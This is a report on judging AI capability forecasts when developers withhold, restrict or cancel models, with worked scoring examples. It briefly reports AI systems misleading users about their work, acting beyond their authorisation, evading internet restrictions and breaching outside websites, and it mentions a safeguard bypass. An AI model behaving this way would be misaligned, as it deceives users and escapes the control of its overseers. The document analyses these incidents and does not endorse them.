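# Evaluating AI capability forecasts when release and access policies change

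## What does it take to check a forecast of AI capability?

A forecast of AI capability is a claim about when AI systems will reach a stated level of performance, or how capable they will be by a stated date. The stated level, called a capability milestone, may be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or the length of task that a model can complete. People publish these forecasts in essays, in surveys and on online forecasting platforms. One such platform, Metaculus, collects probabilities from thousands of users and scores them. AI Digest (2025), a website about AI progress, ran a survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, including the best scores in mathematics and software engineering and the combined revenue of three AI companies.

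Checking a forecast means comparing it with what happened. This is fairly easy for a weather forecast, because anyone can see whether it rained. But a company that trains an AI model decides who may test it, which results to publish and whether to sell it. The outcome of a forecast can therefore depend on a company decision that the forecaster never considered. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each withheld a model from general release in 2026, and both rewrote their safety rules in 2025 or 2026.

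### Four events behind one milestone

A forecast that "AI will be able to do X by date D" may refer to a model having the capability, someone measuring it, the developer or tester disclosing the result, or the model becoming available to users. These events can happen months apart, and their order varies.

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, shows how wide the gaps can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, says staff could first use an early version on February 24, 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an early version for a limited period in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at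 which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time.) Anthropic published its own results on April 7 and announced in the same document that it would not make the model generally available. Some partner organisations got access, for cybersecurity work only. The update log of METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the model under May 8.

Suppose someone had forecast a 16-hour time horizon "by the end of April 2026". Judged by the date of the measurement, the forecast came true in March, if we take METR's estimate at face value. Judged by the date the result appeared on METR's public page, it missed by eight days. If the forecast meant a model open to all users, it had still not come true.

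The date of the capability is the hardest of the four to establish. Nobody observes the day a model acquires an ability, because training takes a long time and developers keep several snapshots along the way. A successful test only proves that the model had the ability by that day. Anthropic reports that early signs during training already pointed to very strong general capabilities, which puts the arrival of at least some of them before February 24 but does not show how long before.

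Measuring a model's capability and publishing the result also take time. METR has to set up access to a new model, choose the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its attempts), run about a thousand trials and check them for cheating. METR says this takes at least one to two weeks and warns of a "significant gap" between starting a measurement and publishing it. Its stated policy is to publish once a model is public and the estimate is sound, but it published its estimate for Mythos Preview while only Anthropic's partners and testers could use the model.

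Developers can also disclose a model's results well before releasing it. OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported strong scores before the model's release, while AI Digest's survey was still open. The people who need a result may also not know it exists. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, was 35 percent. The organisers did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured a score of 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model.

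Until recently, a forecast about Anthropic's models could roughly treat the publication of a system card and the release of the model as one event, because the company did both at the same time. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general commercial release. Since then, a forecast that doesn't specify which event counts can have several defensible outcomes.

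### Resolution criteria, source and window

Forecasting platforms define each event in written resolution criteria, which specify what counts as the event and which source will be used to determine the outcome. To "resolve" a question is to apply these criteria and declare the outcome. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different reasonable interpretations, they have in effect forecast different things, and one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

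Small details in the criteria for judging a forecast can decide the result. AI Digest had a question on the best score by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The organisers refused to count the 71.7 percent that OpenAI had reported for o3 before the model's release, because that figure came from the best of five attempts and their criteria allowed only one.

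The resolution source needs the same care. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has question writers decide whether they want to forecast what a particular source will publish or the "true answer", with the source serving only as a convenient proxy. Metaculus assumes the true answer by default, and its administrators try to find an equivalent if a source goes out of use. A question writer can override this by stating that only publications from the named source count. The choice matters a great deal in AI because a question tied to METR's page is about disclosure, while one about the true answer leans towards the capability or its measurement and may have to wait for late evidence. Metaculus allows for this delay in questions about when something will happen by having forecasters predict the date the criteria were met, even if the proof comes later.

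The forecast window is the time between when a forecast is made and when it falls due. Metaculus gives each question an open date when forecasting starts, a close date when it stops, and a resolution date when the platform expects to know the outcome. It also asks for deadlines as absolute dates, because someone reading the question ten years later may not be able to tell what "in the next 100 years" meant. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that a longer window gives the world more time to change in ways that leave a question without a clear answer. For example, the media outlet that was supposed to settle it may have closed.

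Questions that break down in this way, which this report calls voided questions, get no score. Metaculus labels them "ambiguous" when the facts remain too uncertain and "annulled" when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question failed. Such assumptions often go unstated, e.g. that a data source will keep its method, or that an organisation will provide information about an event. Many AI questions also assume that developers release what they build.

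Forecasting questions are voided often enough to matter. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical rate on Metaculus at about 8 percent. They had an automated system write 1,499 questions, and an expert forecaster checked a random 100 of them. Three needed voiding, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. The sample is small and few of the questions concerned AI, but the problem is familiar, since each question depended on what somebody published.

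### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question has an outcome, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. Two rules are widely used for yes-or-no questions. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the answer is yes, −ln(1 − p) if it is no

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. Some sources, including Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, omit the minus sign from the log score, which makes higher better but conveys the same information. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69 on every question.

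Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus uses the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, under a naive rule where the score equals the probability given to the actual outcome and higher is better. Someone who reports the true chance of one in six can expect a score of 0.72, while someone who reports 5 percent can expect 0.80, so the naive rule rewards exaggeration.

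Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score, as two lines of algebra show. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the probability they report.

Expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is a square that is zero only when p = q. The expected log score, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when p = q.

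Take two invented forecasters and the 16-hour milestone, due by the end of April 2026. One says 80 percent, the other 40 percent.

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

If the criteria refer to METR's measurement in March, the answer is yes and the first forecaster wins easily, but if they refer to METR's public page, the answer is no and the second forecaster wins. The forecasters' beliefs and the model are the same in both cases. A proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting about the event in the criteria, but it doesn't ensure that anyone cares about that event.

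The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score can never exceed 1, so a forecaster who gives 99.9 percent to an event that does not happen scores hardly worse than one who gives it 99 percent. Under the log score, moving from 99 to 99.9 percent improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not, and a forecast of 100 percent that fails receives an infinite penalty. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

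In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn about accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50 percent, and about averages over different sets of questions. Accuracy is not a proper score, because forecasts of 51 and 99 percent earn the same credit. Averages depend on the questions asked. A forecaster who knows only how often an event of some type happens, and always reports that rate b, can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Anyone can therefore get a good (low) average on questions about remote milestones by giving them all very low probabilities. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 0.134 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues.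 These scores don't show which forecasts better, because the questions were different.

### Why one outcome says little, and why AI questions move together

If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 99 percent will score better than one who says 80 percent whenever it happens, which is four times out of five. It takes many questions for the overconfident forecaster's rare large losses to outweigh the frequent small gains. Metaculus gives this as a reason why scores on individual questions are not very informative.

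Bosse and colleagues treat this as a sampling problem. The right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but each question yields only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one. For example, one forecaster might always say 70 percent and another always 60, on independent questions where the true chance is always 70 percent. After ten questions, the first forecaster has only a 65 percent chance of having the lower (better) total Brier score. After a hundred, that chance is about 84 percent. The expected difference between their scores reaches twice its standard error at roughly 340 questions, far more than most surveys of AI progress contain.

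That calculation is generous in assuming that the questions are independent. AI questions share causes, most obviously individual models. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the highest known score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 to 24 percent. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 that AI Digest had collected before the announcement. o3 also had high reported results in programming, so a person who had expected fast progress did better on several questions because of one event.

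A cancelled release can also shift many forecasts at once. In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A hypothetical set of twenty questions due at the end of that October might cover whether OpenAI would release a new flagship model, whether the best public score would pass some level on each of a dozen benchmarks, and whether METR would list a longer time horizon. The cancellation would have made "no" more likely on the same day for every question that depended on Astra. Scoring those questions as separate successes for the sceptics would count one company decision many times.

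An average over many questions is less informative when their scores are correlated. If every pair among n scores has correlation r, their average is worth about as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about as much as 1.9 independent ones. It is not well known how strongly the outcomes of AI questions correlate. AI Digest found that its respondents' answers were mostly positively correlated across questions, but the outcomes need not follow the same pattern as people's beliefs about them.

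Correlated questions also make contests a poor test of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who faces a batch of questions about US politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both results. One who wants to finish first has a better chance by picking a winner and answering every question as if that result were certain, which brings an excellent score about half the time and a terrible one otherwise. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it rewards honesty with the best expected score, not the best chance of coming first. In AI, many answers could similarly depend on whether the next big model arrives on time. The top scorer in a large group of AI forecasters over a single year may simply have bet correctly on that.

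Metaculus gives less weight to tournament questions that correlate highly with others. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that no hidden variable can affect more than one period. For AI forecasts, two surveys a year apart are therefore more useful than one survey with twice as many questions.

### What developers change, and which events this moves or hides

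A policy change can affect a forecast in two ways. It can delay or prevent one of the four events, or it can hide an event without changing when it happens. The changes that developers made in 2025 and 2026 fall into four kinds: release, access, safety rules and reporting.

A developer may withhold a finished model, delay it or withdraw it after launch. OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Such decisions don't change what a model can do, but they tend to hide it, because outside testers often wait for the release and developers often publish their own results with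 it.

A developer may release a model only to some users or with some abilities blocked. In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. The blocked abilities therefore become available to the partners first, and to everyone else later or never. Restricted access can also hide part of a model's capability from measurement. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers a later version, scores for the public Fable configuration were measured with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so a low score in a blocked field may reflect the safeguards more than the model's ability.

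A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, a few months into the period covered by AI Digest's survey. The survey had four questions on whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels than before. Two had already resolved yes under the old framework. The other two could no longer resolve, because the new framework treated chemical and biological risks differently and dropped persuasion. Replacing the framework did not change any model, but OpenAI stopped reporting risk on the scale the questions relied on.

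Developers can also change the rules for training. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable systems in 2026 and resumed it after cutting the models off from the internet, as Bloomberg reported. Of these changes, only a training pause directly affects the capability itself. If the developer doesn't make up the lost time, the capability is delayed, along with its measurement, disclosure and availability.

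**Reporting.** A developer may stop publishing scores on a benchmark, or may never publish a new model's score. In spring 2025, AI Digest had no public Cybench score for o3. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 58 percent on its own cybersecurity test set, against 23 percent for the earlier o1. From this, AI Digest could only infer that o3 would also do considerably better on Cybench. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI ran Cybench on o3 privately or never ran it. Third-party evaluators can leave gaps too. METR at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon. It cites limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

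A change in a developer's safety rules can delay its model releases. OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and deployment after its AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". An outsider sees only that the release is late. Not every release decision follows from a change in safety rules. Anthropic attributes its decision on Mythos Preview largely to the model's cybersecurity skills, and says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework.

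## Does a milestone count if the model is never released?

Whether a withheld model counts towards a forecast depends on how the question defines the event. Some forecasting questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) count only a product on the market. Others accept a public announcement, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the system.

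### What the questions require

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, its panelists estimated how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this question as "a commercially available AI system" that meets two conditions. It must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

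If a company built such a system but kept it only for its own research, a panelist who followed the definition would have to say that AGI did not exist. A footnote makes the definition less clear, because it describes the event as the first year in which "a commercial AI system" surpasses the best humans at most non-physical work. The footnote raises the human standard and omits both the cost limit and the word "available". A model sold only to a few vetted partners is commercial, but people could disagree about whether it is commercially available.

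Metaculus's question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" can resolve even if nobody outside the company can use the system. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to unmask it, assemble a complicated model car, answer questions in many fields and solve programming problems at interview level. The question resolves on a demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. The date that counts is the first on which the system and its capabilities are "publicly described in a talk, press release, paper, or other report".

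An older version with easier tests, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has "publicly known of" in its title instead of "publicly announced". Going by the titles, a leak would satisfy the older question but not the newer one. But both have the same clause on dates, and its phrase "other report" is broad enough to include a newspaper article, so a leak reported in the press could count for either. A system that stays secret counts for neither. If a developer finished a qualifying system in March and first described it in September, the answer would be September.

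The Metaculus wording is weakest where it relies on the developer's statement, because a company has much to gain from being first to claim AGI. According to The Next Web (2026), an AGI claim drew most of the attention when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The newer question's criteria would require such a claim to be credible and to cover all four abilities, including assembling the model car.

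Other questions depend on a measurement by an outside organization. The same LEAP survey included a question on the longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. When METR listed Claude Mythos Preview in May, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the result with the panel's forecasts. So a model open only to partners could count for this question, though its eligibility for the AGI question would be doubtful at best. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* also relies on METR but requires an Anthropic model of "Claude Opus 4 scale". Outsiders can judge that only if Anthropic discloses enough about the model's size.

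### A market on METR's time horizons

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was a market on the highest 50 percent time horizon of "any AI model released by August 31, 2026". It stayed open until October 31 to give METR time to measure models that came out shortly before the release deadline. An earlier Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, similarly covered models released by the end of February and used METR's figures as of April 30.

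The August market does not define "released", so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview counts. One of the boundaries between the market's answer brackets is at 16 hours, and METR's estimate for the model was 16 hours or more. If partner access counts as a release, the answer must be "16 to 24 hours" or higher. Otherwise, a lower bracket could be correct, unless METR also put a generally available model at 16 hours or more.

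This matters to anyone who uses the market to judge the pace of progress. The market's author calculated that getting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours in August 2025 to 16 hours by the deadline would require a doubling time of roughly 4.5 months. Progress can therefore count as faster or slower than that pace depending on how one word is read. The text leaves room to dispute whichever bracket the author chose after October 31.

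GPT-6 Astra missed the deadline by three days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the rollout started on September 3 with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had delayed the release earlier in the year because of the model's cybersecurity capability. OpenAI plainly had the model before the deadline, but no measurement of it during the buffer could have counted. If OpenAI had begun the same rollout on August 31, traders would have had to argue again about whether access for selected organisations is a release.

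A third market has no release condition. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* covers the longest horizon that METR measures "for any AI system, by the end of 2026", so Mythos Preview qualifies. But its traders bet on thresholds such as more than 16 hours, and an estimate of 16 hours or more could mean exactly 16 hours, which would not meet that threshold.

All three markets still depend on METR. The August market could resolve N/A if METR stopped publishing a headline figure and moved to substantially different benchmarks. A comment under Manifold's August market quotes an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff on the time horizon at the end of 2026. On average, the staff gave the question only about a 60 percent chance of avoiding an "ambiguous" outcome.

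### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) made predictions on many subjects, including the year an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-level scores, but the public could not use either system at the time.

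The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts the milestone as reached in July 2025 and doesn't mention access. That seems right for this question, because a model can do well in a contest without being released. The wording did need some interpretation, though, because the Olympiad awards its medals to students. The institute had to treat "gold-level performance" as equivalent to winning a gold medal.

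If the question had been about when the public could use a gold-level system, July 2025 would have been the wrong month, but not necessarily the wrong year. If announcements fall evenly throughout the year and general release follows g months later, where g is less than 12, the announcement and release fall in different years in g/12 of cases, or a quarter of the time for a three-month delay. A short delay therefore may not change the answer to a question about the year, but it would have changed the answer to a question with a deadline of July 31, 2025. If the company never releases the system, the answers differ even when the forecast is only for a year.

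### Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

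The order is weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

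On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without checking with them. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most powerful models that month, after one of them got around its internet restrictions. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the cancellation were separate events.

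The table applies five wordings to these two models and to Mythos Preview. All dates are in 2026.

| Wording | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Yes, by February 24 | Yes, including during the suspension | Yes, by September 28 at the latest |
| An outside body has measured it | Yes, METR in March | Outside testers examined its safeguards before launch, which is not a capability score | No public result |
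| The developer has announced it | Yes, April 7 | Yes, June 9 | Only as a cancelled release, September 28 |
| Selected users have access | Yes, partner organisations | Yes until June 12; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 by June 30 | No |
| It is on general sale | No | June 9 to 12, and again from July 1 | No |

The Fable 5 column shows why question writers need to distinguish "by" a date from "on" a date. Anthropic had put the model on general sale by June 30, but nobody could buy access that day. LEAP's AGI question is closer to an "on" question, because panelists would vote on whether AGI exists, not on whether someone once sold it. If the government had suspended a qualifying system just before such a vote, a strict reading of "commercially available" would exclude it.

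The product that returned in July also differed from the one Anthropic had suspended. The company added a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the technique in the Amazon report, and this classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. When the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Such substitutions make a released model's score harder to interpret. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, a later version, Fable 5.2, was scored on 113 of the 122 tasks. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explained that the leaderboard excluded the other nine because a fallback model had been involved.

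A question on whether OpenAI would "release GPT-6.1" could resolve yes because the company sold a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Sol, even though it never released the flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 17, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecast that OpenAI would sell a flagship better than GPT-6 Astra by the end of 2026 looks correct, based on OpenAI's own test results, but a forecast that it would sell GPT-6.1 Astra was wrong.

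### The case for counting only releases

Anyone with an account can check whether a model is on sale, and independent testers can try to repeat a claimed result. If unreleased models also count, the judge often has to rely on the developer's word. A negative answer is the hardest to verify. The day after a deadline, a judge can establish that no company sells a qualifying system, but outsiders cannot rule out an unreleased one, and a later disclosure could overturn the result.

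Forecasts about released models are also more closely tied to the effects on work and daily life that many readers care about. LEAP's cost limit, for example, is much easier to apply to a product with a price. OpenAI charges 20 percent less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and an employer can use such prices to compare the cost of a task with a worker's pay. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a system that runs only inside a company.

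A cancelled release can be evidence about ability. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. A person who misreported their work and exceeded their authority would make a poor professional, so if a milestone compares AI with professionals, requiring release may screen out systems that do well on benchmarks but can't be trusted with the job. This argument doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld largely because it was so good at cybersecurity.

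Release makes a milestone's date easy to verify, but not necessarily the capability. Fable 5's users could not test the abilities that its safeguards blocked. Release dates can also move because of interventions that have little to do with technology, so a release-based forecast has to account partly for those interventions. A government order led to Fable 5's suspension, and the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had faced a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

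Whether a milestone requires release affects the probability a forecaster should report. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that a capability will exist by the deadline and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that a company will have put it on sale by then. Their forecast for the sale should be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. A reader who mistakes this for a forecast of the capability will think the forecaster is much less confident about the technology than they are. If the forecaster instead reports 80 percent for the sale and the company withholds the model, their Brier score is worse, at 0.64 instead of 0.31.

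### The case for counting what exists

Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened during developers' internal work, not customers' use of a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. Its models also accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, as The Korea Times reported. A forecast meant to warn a government about such harm would be of little use if it predicted only when a model would go on sale.

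Developers also use models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it sets an "extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. A model that falls short of that bar could still help the company's own researchers. Even a shelved model can contribute to later products. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra in future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends. A record of releases wouldn't show any of this work until a later model went on sale.

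One objection to counting unreleased models is that outsiders may learn about their milestones late or not at all. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website in June, but the company did not notify Australia until September, when it emailed a public mailbox. If a government can go three months without hearing of a breach of its own website, the administrators of a forecasting platform are unlikely to know which models a company is running privately.

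Forecasting questions can still use late evidence if their criteria allow for it. A platform could wait for disclosure and then date the milestone to when the system first met the criteria. Metaculus' AGI questions instead use the date of the first public description, which anyone can check and which doesn't require a release. But this loses part of the advantage of existence-based wording. If a company uses a qualifying system privately for six months before describing it, the recorded date will be six months late for anyone concerned with the risks of that use.

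## What if the developer's own rules decide the outcome?

Some forecasting questions ask whether a developer will declare that one of its models has reached a certain risk level. The developer writes the scale, applies it to its own models and may replace it before the deadline. When OpenAI replaced its scale in April 2025, two of the AI Digest survey's four questions on OpenAI's risk levels were still open. The organisers expected to void both, but later changed their minds about one.

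### Four questions about OpenAI's risk levels

Under the original version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy, which includes self-improvement and avoiding shutdown; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The survey was about "pre-mitigation" ratings, which apply to a research version of the model without the product's extra safety training.

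Each question asked whether OpenAI would report a higher rating by December 31, 2025 than it had given its September 2024 model, o1-preview. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, May 2025) describes the outcomes the organisers expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later published the results with the organisers.

| Area | Rating of o1-preview | Rating needed for Yes | Median forecast | Outcome expected in May 2025 | Final outcome |
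|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Void | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void | Void |

Binksmith and colleagues give o1-preview's starting ratings as low for CBRN and medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI gives them as medium for CBRN and low for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* shows that Epoch AI is right. The forecasts also make more sense with Epoch AI's ratings. If o1-preview had already been at medium for cybersecurity, forecasters would have known the answer to that question in advance, and their median of 60 percent would be hard to explain.

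Ratings of two OpenAI models settled the autonomy and cybersecurity questions early in 2025. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave o3-mini a medium rating for autonomy, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated February 25, gave a research agent the company's first medium rating for cybersecurity. On April 15, OpenAI issued Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has thresholds only for High and Critical, so the company could no longer report a medium rating. If OpenAI had published the Deep Research card in May instead, the organisers might have had to void the cybersecurity question too.

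Version 2 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

### Why the CBRN question ended as a Yes

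Epoch AI's write-up counts the CBRN question as a Yes, although the organisers had planned to void it. The stated reason is that forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating CBRN threats, and GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

That reason is about what GPT-5.2 can do, but the question was about what OpenAI would report. OpenAI's announcements are better evidence for a Yes. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in the biological and chemical category. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August. Either announcement counts only if the judge accepts that High on the new scale implies High on the old one.

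A model met the old High threshold if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it improved assistance enough for anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. The new threshold, reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, requires meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A model that provides this would also seem to meet the old condition about people with basic training, although the 2021 baseline leaves some room for argument. But a model that helped only experts, or only with nuclear weapons, could be High on the old scale and below High on the new one.

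A High announcement under Version 2 is therefore decent evidence for a Yes, but the absence of one would have been weaker evidence for a No. Even the Yes is uncertain, because OpenAI chose to treat the models as High without establishing that they met the threshold.

Metaculus carried the same questions but handled them differently. It resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as Yes. On the CBRN question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), nine forecasters together gave a 40 percent probability in July 2025. A year later, more than six months after the scheduled resolution date, Metaculus still showed no outcome and a forecast of 10 percent, although the same event had been counted as having happened elsewhere. The persuasion question was also still open, at 15 percent, down from 52 percent in February 2025. The groups of forecasters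 were tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence of informed opinion.

### What one ruling does to the score

If all three answers are Yes, the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.1225 for autonomy and 0.49 for CBRN. Their mean is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent on every question. Voiding the CBRN question lowers the mean to 0.141, which looks like a good result.

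| Treatment | Questions scored | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN and persuasion both void, as planned in May | 2 | 0.141 |
| CBRN Yes, persuasion void, as in the final write-up | 3 | 0.258 |
| CBRN Yes, persuasion No | 4 | 0.233 |
| CBRN Yes, persuasion Yes | 4 | 0.283 |
| Both No, because OpenAI never reported High on the old scale | 4 | 0.133 |

The last row follows the question's wording most literally. OpenAI did not report a pre-mitigation score of High on CBRN in 2025, because it had stopped giving such scores. A strict reader could resolve the question as No, and the crowd's forecast would then score best in the table.

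The log score shows the same reversal. The crowd's mean score is 0.715 with the CBRN question and 0.471 without it, while a constant 50 percent forecast scores 0.693. Whether the crowd beat that constant forecast therefore depends on a ruling that the organisers themselves reversed. With so few questions, all about one company, neither result would be strong evidence about the crowd's skill.

### How voiding can favour the wrong forecaster

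Voiding seems neutral because nobody gains or loses points on the question. It is neutral on average only if the chance of voiding doesn't depend on how the question would have come out. Let q be the true chance of an event, v₁ the chance that the judge voids the question if the event happens, and v₀ the chance if it doesn't. Among the questions that remain, the share of Yes answers is

q(1 − v₁) / [q(1 − v₁) + (1 − q)(1 − v₀)]

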